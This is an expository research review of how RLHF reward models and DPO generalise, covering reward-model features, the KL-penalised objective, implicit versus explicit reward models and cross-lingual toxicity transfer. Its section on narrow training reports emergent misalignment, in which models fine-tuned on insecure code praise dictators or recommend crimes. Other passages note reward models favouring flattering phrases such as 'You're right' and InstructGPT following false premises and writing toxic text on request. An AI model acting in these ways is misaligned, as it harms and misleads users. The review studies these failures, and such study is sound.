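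The benefit of more data depended on the type of test. Models of all sizes improved steadily on tests of responses with deceptive flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written answer to the wrong question. On tests with correct answers, in areas such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all the tests, the 7-billion-parameter model on only some, and the smallest model on none. More data didn't help models of any size on tests of subjective preferences, including users' votes on chatbot responses.

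Wang and colleagues think style explains part of the last result. As training went on, the reward models gave less weight to length and formatting, while many of the human and AI judges in the subjective tests still favoured them. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally beat the 7-billion one, but more data still brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that forum voters and the judges also differ in other preferences. Under the linear account, this would cause problems because no single set of weights can fit two groups who want different things.

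A smaller experiment better supports the pretrained-concepts explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone. It predicted people's choices between chatbot responses 62.9% of the time, against 62.8% for a model trained on the same number of pairs from the whole of StackExchange. On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, the mathematics model scored 83.3% and the other 84.4%. Mathematics posts can't have taught the model much about ordinary conversation, so it must have learned to reward something that mathematics answers and chatbot responses share, which could be relevance or clarity but could also be length.

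Starting from one of these models made a small set of human labels more useful. A 72-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on only about 7,000 human comparisons picked the correct program in one coding test 78.8% of the time if it had first trained on the forum votes, and 70.5% if it hadn't. With 800,000 comparisons, the advantage shrank to 0.1 percentage points (82.4% against 82.3%). Useful representations seem to matter most when labels are scarce, though here millions of earlier votes had helped to shape them.

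### The features that reward models use

Some researchers have looked for the features inside reward models, mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that matches the formula r = w · φ almost exactly. They trained a dictionary on a Llama 3 model's activations as it read ordinary web text, without any preference data. They then froze the dictionary and used about 80,000 comparisons to train a reward model whose score was a weighted sum of the dictionary's features. One feature associated with preferred responses was active on text about privacy, respect and responsible communication, and another on calculations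 and programming. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions from examples of text that activated each feature.

This comes close to showing that a model can learn preferences by weighting features it already has. But the researchers kept training the layers below the dictionary, so the features themselves may have changed.

Other work breaks a reward down into features. *SAFER* (2025) finds the features whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected responses, then keeps those that GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety. *IR³* (2026) expresses a reconstructed reward as a sum over features to identify which ones produce high scores for bad behaviour.

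The selected features can be silly. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, found features that lowered the score for web addresses and for "I don't know". Others raised it for "You're right" and for "Thank you. No problem!" Adding that last phrase to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score.

The reward model was trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, and a reader of the write-up searched those comparisons for web addresses. Only the rejected response contained "https://" in 940 pairs, and only the preferred one did in 199. So the penalty reflects a real pattern in the labels, which probably arose because assistants of that period often made up links. It is still a poor rule for judging helpfulness, because many links are useful.

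The write-up also mentions features that looked closer to helpfulness, such as staying on topic. Removing the identified features usually explained only part of a difference in score, and the base model was small and old. The author thinks reward models get most of their features from pretraining, but calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis.

### Narrow training that shifts a broad trait

If a trait has a shared representation, narrow training should be able to change it across many topics, including for the worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code, a result they named emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared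 when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

This was supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, but it raises the same question of why training on one topic should affect behaviour on others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts two explanations. One is that bad code is evidence about the kind of author the model is imitating, so training on it shifts a general representation of the author that affects every topic. The other is that training changes whatever helps with the narrow task and happens to disturb other behaviour.

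Nadaf looked for the shared representation by having a 14-billion-parameter assistant process the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing them as cautious. Since the wording didn't change, any difference in activations reflected the supposed speaker. These differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects.

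Nadaf then removed those directions from the model's activations throughout narrow fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects increased broad misalignment. On the linear account, this could be because examples from different subjects share fewer incidental features, so what they have in common is mainly the trait.

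This evidence falls short of proof for three reasons. Nadaf tested one model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, so the shared directions may not come from pretraining. Removing them also prevented the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked learning more generally. Finally, the model's answers did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found between insecure and educational code. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

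Other experiments help a little with the question of origin. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. The activations predicted how aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards, even when they came from the pretrained model rather than the assistant. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter assistant on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adding a direction for honesty, found in the assistant before this fine-tuning, lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%, so the fine-tuning evidently hadn't erased the representation of honesty.

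*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad effect as contested, and notes that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or the threshold changes. Experiments that add or remove a representation are therefore stronger evidence for a shared trait than these rates are.

### Concepts or familiar text

Most of these results are also consistent with the view that reward models don't use concepts at all. A reward model may instead learn what approved text looks like. Pretraining covers so much text that nearly any response resembles something in it, so the model could score responses to new prompts well by how closely they resemble approved text. It would then fail when a good response looks unusual or a bad one looks like a typical good answer.

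Some of the evidence fits this reading better. The features for web addresses and thanks match surface text. Early in WorldPM's training, the reward model was already 82% accurate when forum voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% accurate when they preferred the shorter one. Overtrained policies in *Constitutional AI* also learned to answer hostile questions with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

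But the models came to rely on more than length. As Wang and colleagues added data, accuracy kept rising on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter, with little loss on the others. The models also got better at rejecting fluent answers to the wrong question, which should be hard to do by simple matching. They may still have been using subtler surface cues, which accuracy alone can't rule out.

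The most direct test uses pairs on topics absent from training, in which the familiar-looking response is the worse one. One pair could set a blunt but correct answer against a courteous one that misses the point. A reward model that represents relevance should score the blunt answer higher, if its training comparisons gave relevance enough weight. The GENIES tests evaluate reward models under broadly similar shifts.

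A correction should also spread further if the reward model has learned a broad concept than if it matches familiar text. Suppose a reward model penalises every web address, and researchers add a few hundred comparisons about cooking in which the response with a useful link is preferred. If the model already has a feature for useful sources, training can give that feature more weight, and the model should also get better at judging links in legal or medical answers. If it is matching familiar text, most of the improvement should stay in cooking. Higher scores for all links would not be evidence of the broad concept, because they only require a feature for web addresses.

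Researchers could also adapt Nadaf's removal experiment by finding a representation of relevance in a pretrained model, removing it while training a reward model on comparisons, and testing whether the reward model still recognises relevant answers on new topics. If it does, it must be relying on something other than that representation. The pretrained model should have had no instruction or preference training, because earlier feedback might have created the representation.

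## How reinforcement learning carries the score to new prompts

A reward model can only score text that a policy or a person has already written. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change what the policy writes, so the policy's responses to new prompts reflect whatever the reward model has learned, whether a broad concept of helpfulness or a rule about familiar-looking text.

### One round of training

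The policy answers a batch of prompts, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable, as in InstructGPT's last stage. The adjusted policy then answers the next batch. Researchers call this on-policy training because the responses come from the current policy rather than a fixed collection.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, describe a version in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt. They subtract the prompt's average score from each response's score and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers the barking-dog question once with A (polite, practical advice), once with B (polite evasion) and once with C (an insult). The scores of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 become 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30, so the update favours A, slightly favours B and suppresses C. If the three responses had been A, A and B, B would have been below average and the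 update would have suppressed it. An evasive reply can therefore gain probability early in training and lose it once the policy usually does better. Subtracting the average also removes any constant that could be added to all of a prompt's scores without changing how its responses compare.

Many RLHF projects use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much one update can change the probability of a response.

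The criterion has to generalise a second time after training, when the policy answers users' prompts, usually without a reward model to check the answers. Training can improve these answers too because the same weights handle every prompt. An update that makes practical suggestions more probable after a question about a dog can also make them more probable after a question about a neighbour's drum kit.

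### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy writes, r is the reward model's score, and E means the average over prompts and responses. π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the KL penalty. For one prompt, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

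KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

with the sum running over all possible responses. It is zero if the two policies agree and large if π often writes responses that π_ref rarely would. The number β sets the price of each unit of divergence.

A reference policy that can give only three replies about the dog might write A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.3. If training doesn't change it, its average score is 0.25 and there is no penalty. If it always writes A, its score rises to 1.5, but its divergence from the reference policy is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. With β = 1, subtracting that penalty leaves a total of −0.11, which is lower than the 0.25 it had without training. The best total, 0.60, comes from a policy that mixes the replies.

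One can find the mixture by asking when moving a little probability from one response to another stops helping. This happens when r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the same for every response, since otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability towards the response with the higher value. Rearranging gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof for any finite set of options.

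| Response | Score | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polite, practical advice | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| B: polite evasion | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| C: insult | −1 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At β = 1, training nearly eliminates the insult but barely changes how often the model gives the evasive reply, which was the most common before training. Halving β makes A the usual answer, and as β approaches zero, A's probability approaches 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that this collapse onto one response would be undesirable even if the reward perfectly captured what people want, because a language model is supposed to produce a range of text. An imperfect reward is another reason to avoid a low β, since heavy optimisation can raise the score while quality falls.

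The formula also shows how much the result depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes a brilliant reply, with a score of 5, once in a million attempts. At β = 1, the best policy would still write it only about once in 12,000. On-policy training also can't reward a response until the policy produces it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), an overview of the field, similarly describes methods that collect preferences on a policy's own responses as mostly reshaping what the policy already does, and only to a lesser extent adding new behaviour.

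### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the solution to remove the reinforcement learning altogether. If the best policy has this form, then one can work backwards from a policy to the score for which it would be best:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + an amount that depends only on the prompt

That last amount cancels in any comparison. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons in one stage. For a comparison in which a labeler preferred A to B, the loss is

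loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

We can check this against the table. At β = 1, A's probability is multiplied by 2.45 and B's by 0.90. The ratio of these factors is 2.72, whose natural logarithm is 1, the original gap between the scores.

DPO requires no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training. In effect, the policy is its own reward model. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and they call a separate network with a scoring layer an explicit one.

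According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), the most capable models of the time were almost always trained using a reward model and on-policy training, and earlier comparisons by academic, industry and open-source groups had found that this worked better. The paper sets out to explain why, if DPO optimises the same thing with less machinery, the longer route gives better results.

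### A theorem that says it shouldn't matter

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of reward functions, and training must find the exact optimum in both cases. If training uses a reference policy, the network must also be able to represent the best policy that DPO could find. Under these conditions, the result holds regardless of the number of comparisons or the range of responses they cover.

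The condition on what the networks can represent is plausible, because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same starting network. An objection from information theory applies even when the theorem doesn't. According to the data processing inequality, passing data through another step can lose information about its source but can't add any. All the human judgement is in the comparisons, so a reward model retains at most that much, and using it to score new responses adds no new human preferences.

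To test whether the advantage was real, the researchers returned to summarising Reddit posts, using the open Pythia models. They trained the policy and the reward model on the same comparisons from the same supervised checkpoint, and the reward model had only one extra layer. They used DPO's loss for both the offline and on-policy versions, so a difference between optimisers couldn't explain the result. For the on-policy version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new comparison for DPO.

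GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the summaries from the on-policy version. Running ordinary DPO for twice as long didn't close the gap. A policy that had already gone through DPO improved further when the researchers trained it on its own summaries, ranked by a reward model, with no additional human data. The comparisons evidently contained information that the policy hadn't learned in the first round of DPO.

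### Explanations that don't fit

The obvious explanation is that feedback on a policy's own responses is more useful than feedback on responses from another source. Swamy and colleagues think this explanation needs a mechanism, because the feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons.

Others had suggested that DPO fails to keep the policy close enough to the reference policy, because it applies the KL penalty only through the responses in its dataset. This probably contributes to the gap, but both versions in the experiment had the same penalty, and earlier work that added a proper KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

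A reward model might also be able to use a wider variety of data than a policy. To test this, researchers narrowed the data by drawing all the responses from the supervised policy and having GPT-4o choose the winners. On-policy training still improved on DPO.

The explanation most relevant to generalisation is that RLHF may work better because it trains on more prompts. People can compare only so many responses, but a reward model can score responses to any number of prompts. Even if the extra scores add no information in the strict sense, they could make a good policy easier to find, just as extra numbers make a sudoku easier even though it already has only one solution. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training set by adding the prompts from supervised fine-tuning to the on-policy stage, the win rate barely changed.

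So in this experiment the benefit came from scoring new responses to prompts that the comparisons already covered, not from scoring more prompts. Hou and colleagues found something similar in a larger setting with conversation, mathematics and code. Performance rose early in policy training, after which more data brought only marginal gains even though the reward kept rising. For the reward model's own training data, however, they found that more prompts helped more than additional responses to the same prompts. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on varied comparisons before collecting a large set of unlabeled prompts.

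The unlabeled prompts may still be useful. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, they were more Reddit posts, and the test was to summarise Reddit posts. A policy that has already practised on thousands of them may have little to learn from another thousand. Practising on a task missing from the comparisons could help much more if the reward model scores it correctly, but the experiment didn't test this.

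### Judging may be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. Their example of a maze illustrates the difference, although they offer it as a case where a reward model could benefit from more varied data than a policy. A model can learn to judge routes from comparisons in which a route that reaches the goal without going through a wall beats any other kind of route, but to learn to walk the maze from comparisons, it needs enough data to settle which direction is best in every cell.

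This argument has a gap if the reward model and the policy are equally large networks. They can then represent equally many functions, so counting functions gives no reason to expect the reward model to need fewer examples. The researchers therefore also assume that networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. Other research on deep learning gives this assumption some support. On this account, training on the comparisons produces a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that aren't best for any simple reward.

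If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than producing. The researchers tried two ways of arranging this.

- They shortened the task to writing two-word summaries, which requires almost no planning. On-policy training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- They replaced the labelers' judgement with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. To score a summary this way, a model would need to know the human-written one, and then it could just copy it. On-policy training brought no improvement, while another pass of ordinary DPO brought a slight one.

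Another experiment fits this account. When the researchers used reward models only to choose the best of several summaries, reward models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as those the same size as the policy.

This is decent evidence, but both tests changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries vary less, so ranking 25 attempts helps less. A reward model that has learned a word-overlap score badly will give poor feedback for that reason alone. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. They also expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited comparisons, but in their data it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the dataset's size.

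### Features or tokens

Several studies found that the implicit reward model in DPO ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately than an explicit one, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found this consistently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes one possible explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them.

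Razin and colleagues prove that a model trained with DPO can score correct responses highly without being able to generate them. DPO's score depends on how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference policy, so a correct answer can go from extremely improbable to slightly less improbable and still get a high score. They demonstrated this with the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed tour that visits each point in a network exactly once. Checking a tour is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A model with a billion parameters, trained as an implicit reward model, never produced a correct tour, even though it told correct tours from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

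Their own explanation is that the two kinds of reward model generalise through different things. Take an explicit reward model with fixed features φ, as in the linear account of how comparisons select concepts. One training step on a comparison changes the score of some new response in proportion to

φ(new) · (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected))

The new response's score rises if its features resemble those of the preferred response more than those of the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either. In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on the particular tokens. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one polite opening more probable can make a differently worded polite opening less probable. The second reply then loses score because it is similar in meaning to the first.

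The researchers tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they treated as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit reward models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training on one wording had made the implicit models rank the other wordings in the wrong order.

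Real preference data gave a weaker version of the same result. Razin and colleagues trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat and tested them on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Explicit reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones. On mathematics and code, which differed from the training data in subject as well as wording, implicit models did as well or better.

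I think these results support the idea that explicit reward models use concepts from pretraining, because an explicit scoring layer generalised to new wording where token probabilities didn't. They don't suggest that the layer helps with new subjects.

They are harder to weigh against Swamy and colleagues' explanation. If a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them, the difficulty of producing them can't be what makes it a poor judge. But Swamy and colleagues were asking which route gives a better policy, and the tour-finding model is useless as a policy. On-policy training wouldn't help, since the model never writes a correct tour for the reward model to score. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that either route can give the better policy, depending on whether it is the reward model or the policy that can't represent the right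 answer. All of this work used fairly small models.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

DPO and RLHF both learn from comparisons. A separate question is whether either beats imitating good responses when the prompts change. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to answer it, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. TheSFT, RLHF and best-of-16 methods were compared. In best-of-16, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. This uses the reward model without changing the policy, so it helps separate the effect of the score from the effect of reinforcement learning.

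The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. Best-of-16 did best on both kinds of text, followed by RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF was no more robust to the change than supervised fine-tuning.

The reward model agreed with labelers on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons, and labelers also agree with one another less often about news. Its ability to score summaries may therefore have carried over almost completely. Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16 did worse on news because the supervised policy wrote worse summaries to choose from.

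The instruction-following experiments used models from another project, AlpacaFarm, and tested them on two further sets of prompts. One was a mixture of existing instruction datasets, and the other contained instructions with several steps that often build on each other. RLHF scored highest on every set. Its performance dropped about as much as the other methods' on the mixture, but clearly less on the multi-step instructions.

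According to the paper's abstract, RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, particularly as new prompts differ more from the training prompts. According to its more cautious discussion, the results are mixed after accounting for how well each method did on familiar prompts. I'd rely on the discussion, because the claim about large differences depends on one set of multi-step instructions.

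A small human check on GPT-4's judgements also did not confirm RLHF's advantage on news. People judged 25 inputs from each summarisation test. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries to the human-written ones 24% of the time and the supervised summaries only 8% of the time, while people preferred each to the human-written ones 30% of the time. Twenty-five articles are far too few to show that the two policies were equally good.

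### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues also measured how RLHF affected variety by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They measured how many different word sequences the summaries contained and how similar they were in meaning. By both measures, RLHF summaries of the same post were much less varied than those of the supervised policy. Summaries of different posts were also slightly less varied, so the policy seemed to be moving towards one style regardless of the input. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

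The reward model alone can't explain this, because best-of-16 used the same one and its summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the supervised policy's by the first two measures. Something about how reinforcement learning changes the policy must contribute. The researchers found no meaningful differences in variety for instruction following, although they suspect their measures don't work well on longer responses.

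According to the formula for the best policy, a higher β should preserve more variety, because it keeps the policy closer to the more varied reference policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* even claims that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every response the reference policy could write keeps some probability. But that probability can be very small. The insult in the example keeps 0.06 or 0.01, and even one in a billion would be above zero. When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the policy got worse and its summaries became less varied, so training had evidently not reached the policy that the formula describes.

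*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one reason why it might not, in a setting where a program marks each answer right or wrong. The ideal policy would produce only right answers and otherwise keep the proportions of the reference policy, but the network may be unable to represent it. If it can't and β is low, any gain in the share of right answers outweighs the loss of variety, so training tends towards policies that repeat a few safe answers. This explains collapse at low β but not Kirk and colleagues' result at high β, for which I don't know a good explanation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies in many areas of reinforcement learning settle on a few options even when many are equally rewarded, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

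Some loss of variety is harmless or even desirable for helpfulness, because it removes replies like the insulting one about the dog. The loss matters more when the model writes stories, or when users would each have preferred a different good answer.

### When a program can check the answer

Much of the recent enthusiasm for reinforcement learning comes from mathematics and code. Swamy and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Chu and colleagues and by Setlur and colleagues, as finding similar benefits from reinforcement learning where a verifier checks the answer. These findings may not show that RLHF generalises better than imitation, because a program that compares an answer with the correct one is as reliable on a new problem as on an old one, so only the policy has to generalise. With helpfulness, the reward has to generalise too, and a policy could learn perfectly from its rewards and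 still learn the wrong thing.

Hou and colleagues trained a reward model on human preferences and on solutions to mathematics and coding problems labeled right or wrong. The model then scored new solutions without checking them. They used it to train a supervised policy with PPO, sampling four responses per prompt. Both models had 9 billion parameters. PPO raised the policy's accuracy from 48.2% to 51.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 21% to 24% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, went from 85.3% to 85.0%.

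These gains are modest, and the reward model could have supported larger ones. Using it to pick the best of several solutions improved accuracy on reasoning tasks considerably more than policy training did. Larger policies also gained less from a reward model of fixed size. On AlignBench, a test of general preferences in Chinese, performance dropped significantly when the policy wrote 16 responses per prompt during training. Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate rewards or the optimisation methods may be limiting RLHF.

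The experiment started with a policy already trained by imitation, so it measures what reinforcement learning adds to imitation, not how well it would replace it. To compare the two methods fairly on helpfulness, researchers would train one policy on more demonstrations and another on more comparisons, using equal amounts of labelers' time, and have people judge both on kinds of prompts that were in neither policy's training data.

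## How far the criteria carry over to new people, languages and tasks

The easiest test of how well RLHF generalises is an ordinary request from a customer whose prompts were not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues found that, on such requests, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from, 85% of the time. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prefix to get it to follow instructions. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

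The requests came from people using early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts customers wrote for GPT-3, most of which aren't phrased as instructions. The results were similar.

### New labelers and a wider range of requests

A reward model could learn the tastes of particular labelers instead of a criterion that people share. To check, the researchers split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. The models predicted the preferences of familiar labelers with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labelers with 69.6% accuracy, so they kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing.

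But all five groups came from the same team of contractors, who had followed the same instructions. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The experiment shows that the reward model wasn't just imitating individual labelers, but not that people outside the team would agree with it.

The range of requests in training seems to matter more than the number of examples. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. RLHF can't explain all of the difference, because a model trained only to imitate InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations also did slightly better than both. The public collections favour tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification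 and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Requests in French and questions about code

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it involved code. When given a French request for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with more story requests in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When shown a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly.

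The tendency to do what a prompt asks carried over to French, which GPT-3 could already write. This fits the idea that preference training selects among abilities a pretrained model already has.

The evidence is thin, however. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often InstructGPT succeeded. InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, and GPT-3 answered the question about the program around half the time. InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations before any reinforcement learning, so these examples can't show how much the preference comparisons contributed.

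Instruction-following also carried over to prompts where it did harm. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

### Non-toxic when asked to be

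InstructGPT's results on toxicity depended almost entirely on the instructions the model was given. Ouyang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of opening passages for testing whether a model continues them with toxic text. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, and had labelers rate continuations of 1,729 of the prompts.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be safe and respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and the labelers' ratings showed the same pattern. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

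So InstructGPT had mostly learned to do what the user wanted, and was civil when the user wanted that. This fits its training data, in which labelers put helpfulness first. Toxic responses also seem to have been rare in that data, so the reward model may have had few chances to learn about them. Sexual content, violent content and insults to protected groups came up too rarely in customers' requests for the researchers to find significant differences between their models.

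The supervised model, which hadn't gone through reinforcement learning, was the least toxic. But its continuations followed least well from the prompts, and labelers liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest it may have written very short or degenerate text, which would get a low toxicity score however poor it was.

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, such as sentences that differ in a person's gender. When instructed to be respectful, it scored as more biased because it became more certain of one sentence in each pair, whether or not that sentence was the stereotyped one.

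### English training and seventeen languages

InstructGPT's training mixed toxicity with everything else that labelers cared about. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) isolated toxicity by using direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train models only to prefer non-toxic English text. They then tested the models in 17 languages.

Their 24,576 comparisons came from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Lee and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and had a small model, GPT-2 medium, continue each one twice, once normally and once while a toxicity classifier steered it towards abusive text. They counted the normal continuation as preferred. No labeler chose between the two, so the experiment shows how a preference generalises once a model has it, but not whether training on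 people's judgements would have produced the same preference.

For each test prompt, the models generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens each. The table gives the probability that Perspective API rated at least one of the 25 as toxic, averaged over the 17 languages.

| Model | Parameters | Before training | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
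| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because of how they were trained rather than their size. To save computing power, the researchers trained only small add-on modules for these models, with less than 2% as many trainable parameters as full training. They think this explains most of the difference.

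The training made all six models write less fluently, by the researchers' measure, and made the Llama and Aya models' text less varied. But the larger BLOOM model's scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed in the four languages the researchers checked.

The policies may have learned to write in the style of neutral reporting, which is narrower than learning to avoid abuse. After training, mGPT continued an English threat of violence as though it were a quotation in a news report, and did much the same in Spanish. The preferred continuations in the training data were ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences, so a shift towards neutral reporting would also have lowered toxicity. In Chinese, a threat to kill a family became a promise to judge the people addressed, which is milder but still hostile. Three examples can't show how common either pattern is.

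### Why a preference crosses languages

To explain the transfer, Li, Yong and Bach looked at individual neurons in mGPT. A neuron responds when the network's representation of the text matches a certain pattern. It then adds a fixed vector to that representation, which makes some next words more likely and others less. The researchers trained a simple classifier on English comments to find a direction in the network that corresponds to toxicity. Of the 100 neurons whose vectors pointed most closely in that direction, 36 were active when mGPT continued toxic English prompts.

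Many of these neurons were multilingual. One promoted words about sex in English, Russian, Spanish and several other languages. When the researchers suppressed all 36 of these neurons, out of 196,608 in the network, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on the detector's scale. English-only preference training had also made these neurons less active in the other languages.

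If transfer depends on shared representations, English training should help most in languages that the model represents similarly to English. The researchers measured this similarity by checking, across translations of 200 prompts, how often a sentence's representation could be used to identify its English counterpart. The more often this worked for a language, the more the toxicity of the model's output in that language fell, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

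Training mGPT on English-only comparisons also reduced its toxicity in Korean, and the size of that effect depended on how far the model used the same internal mechanisms for toxic text in both languages. This is some of the best evidence that preference training can act on a concept the model already has.

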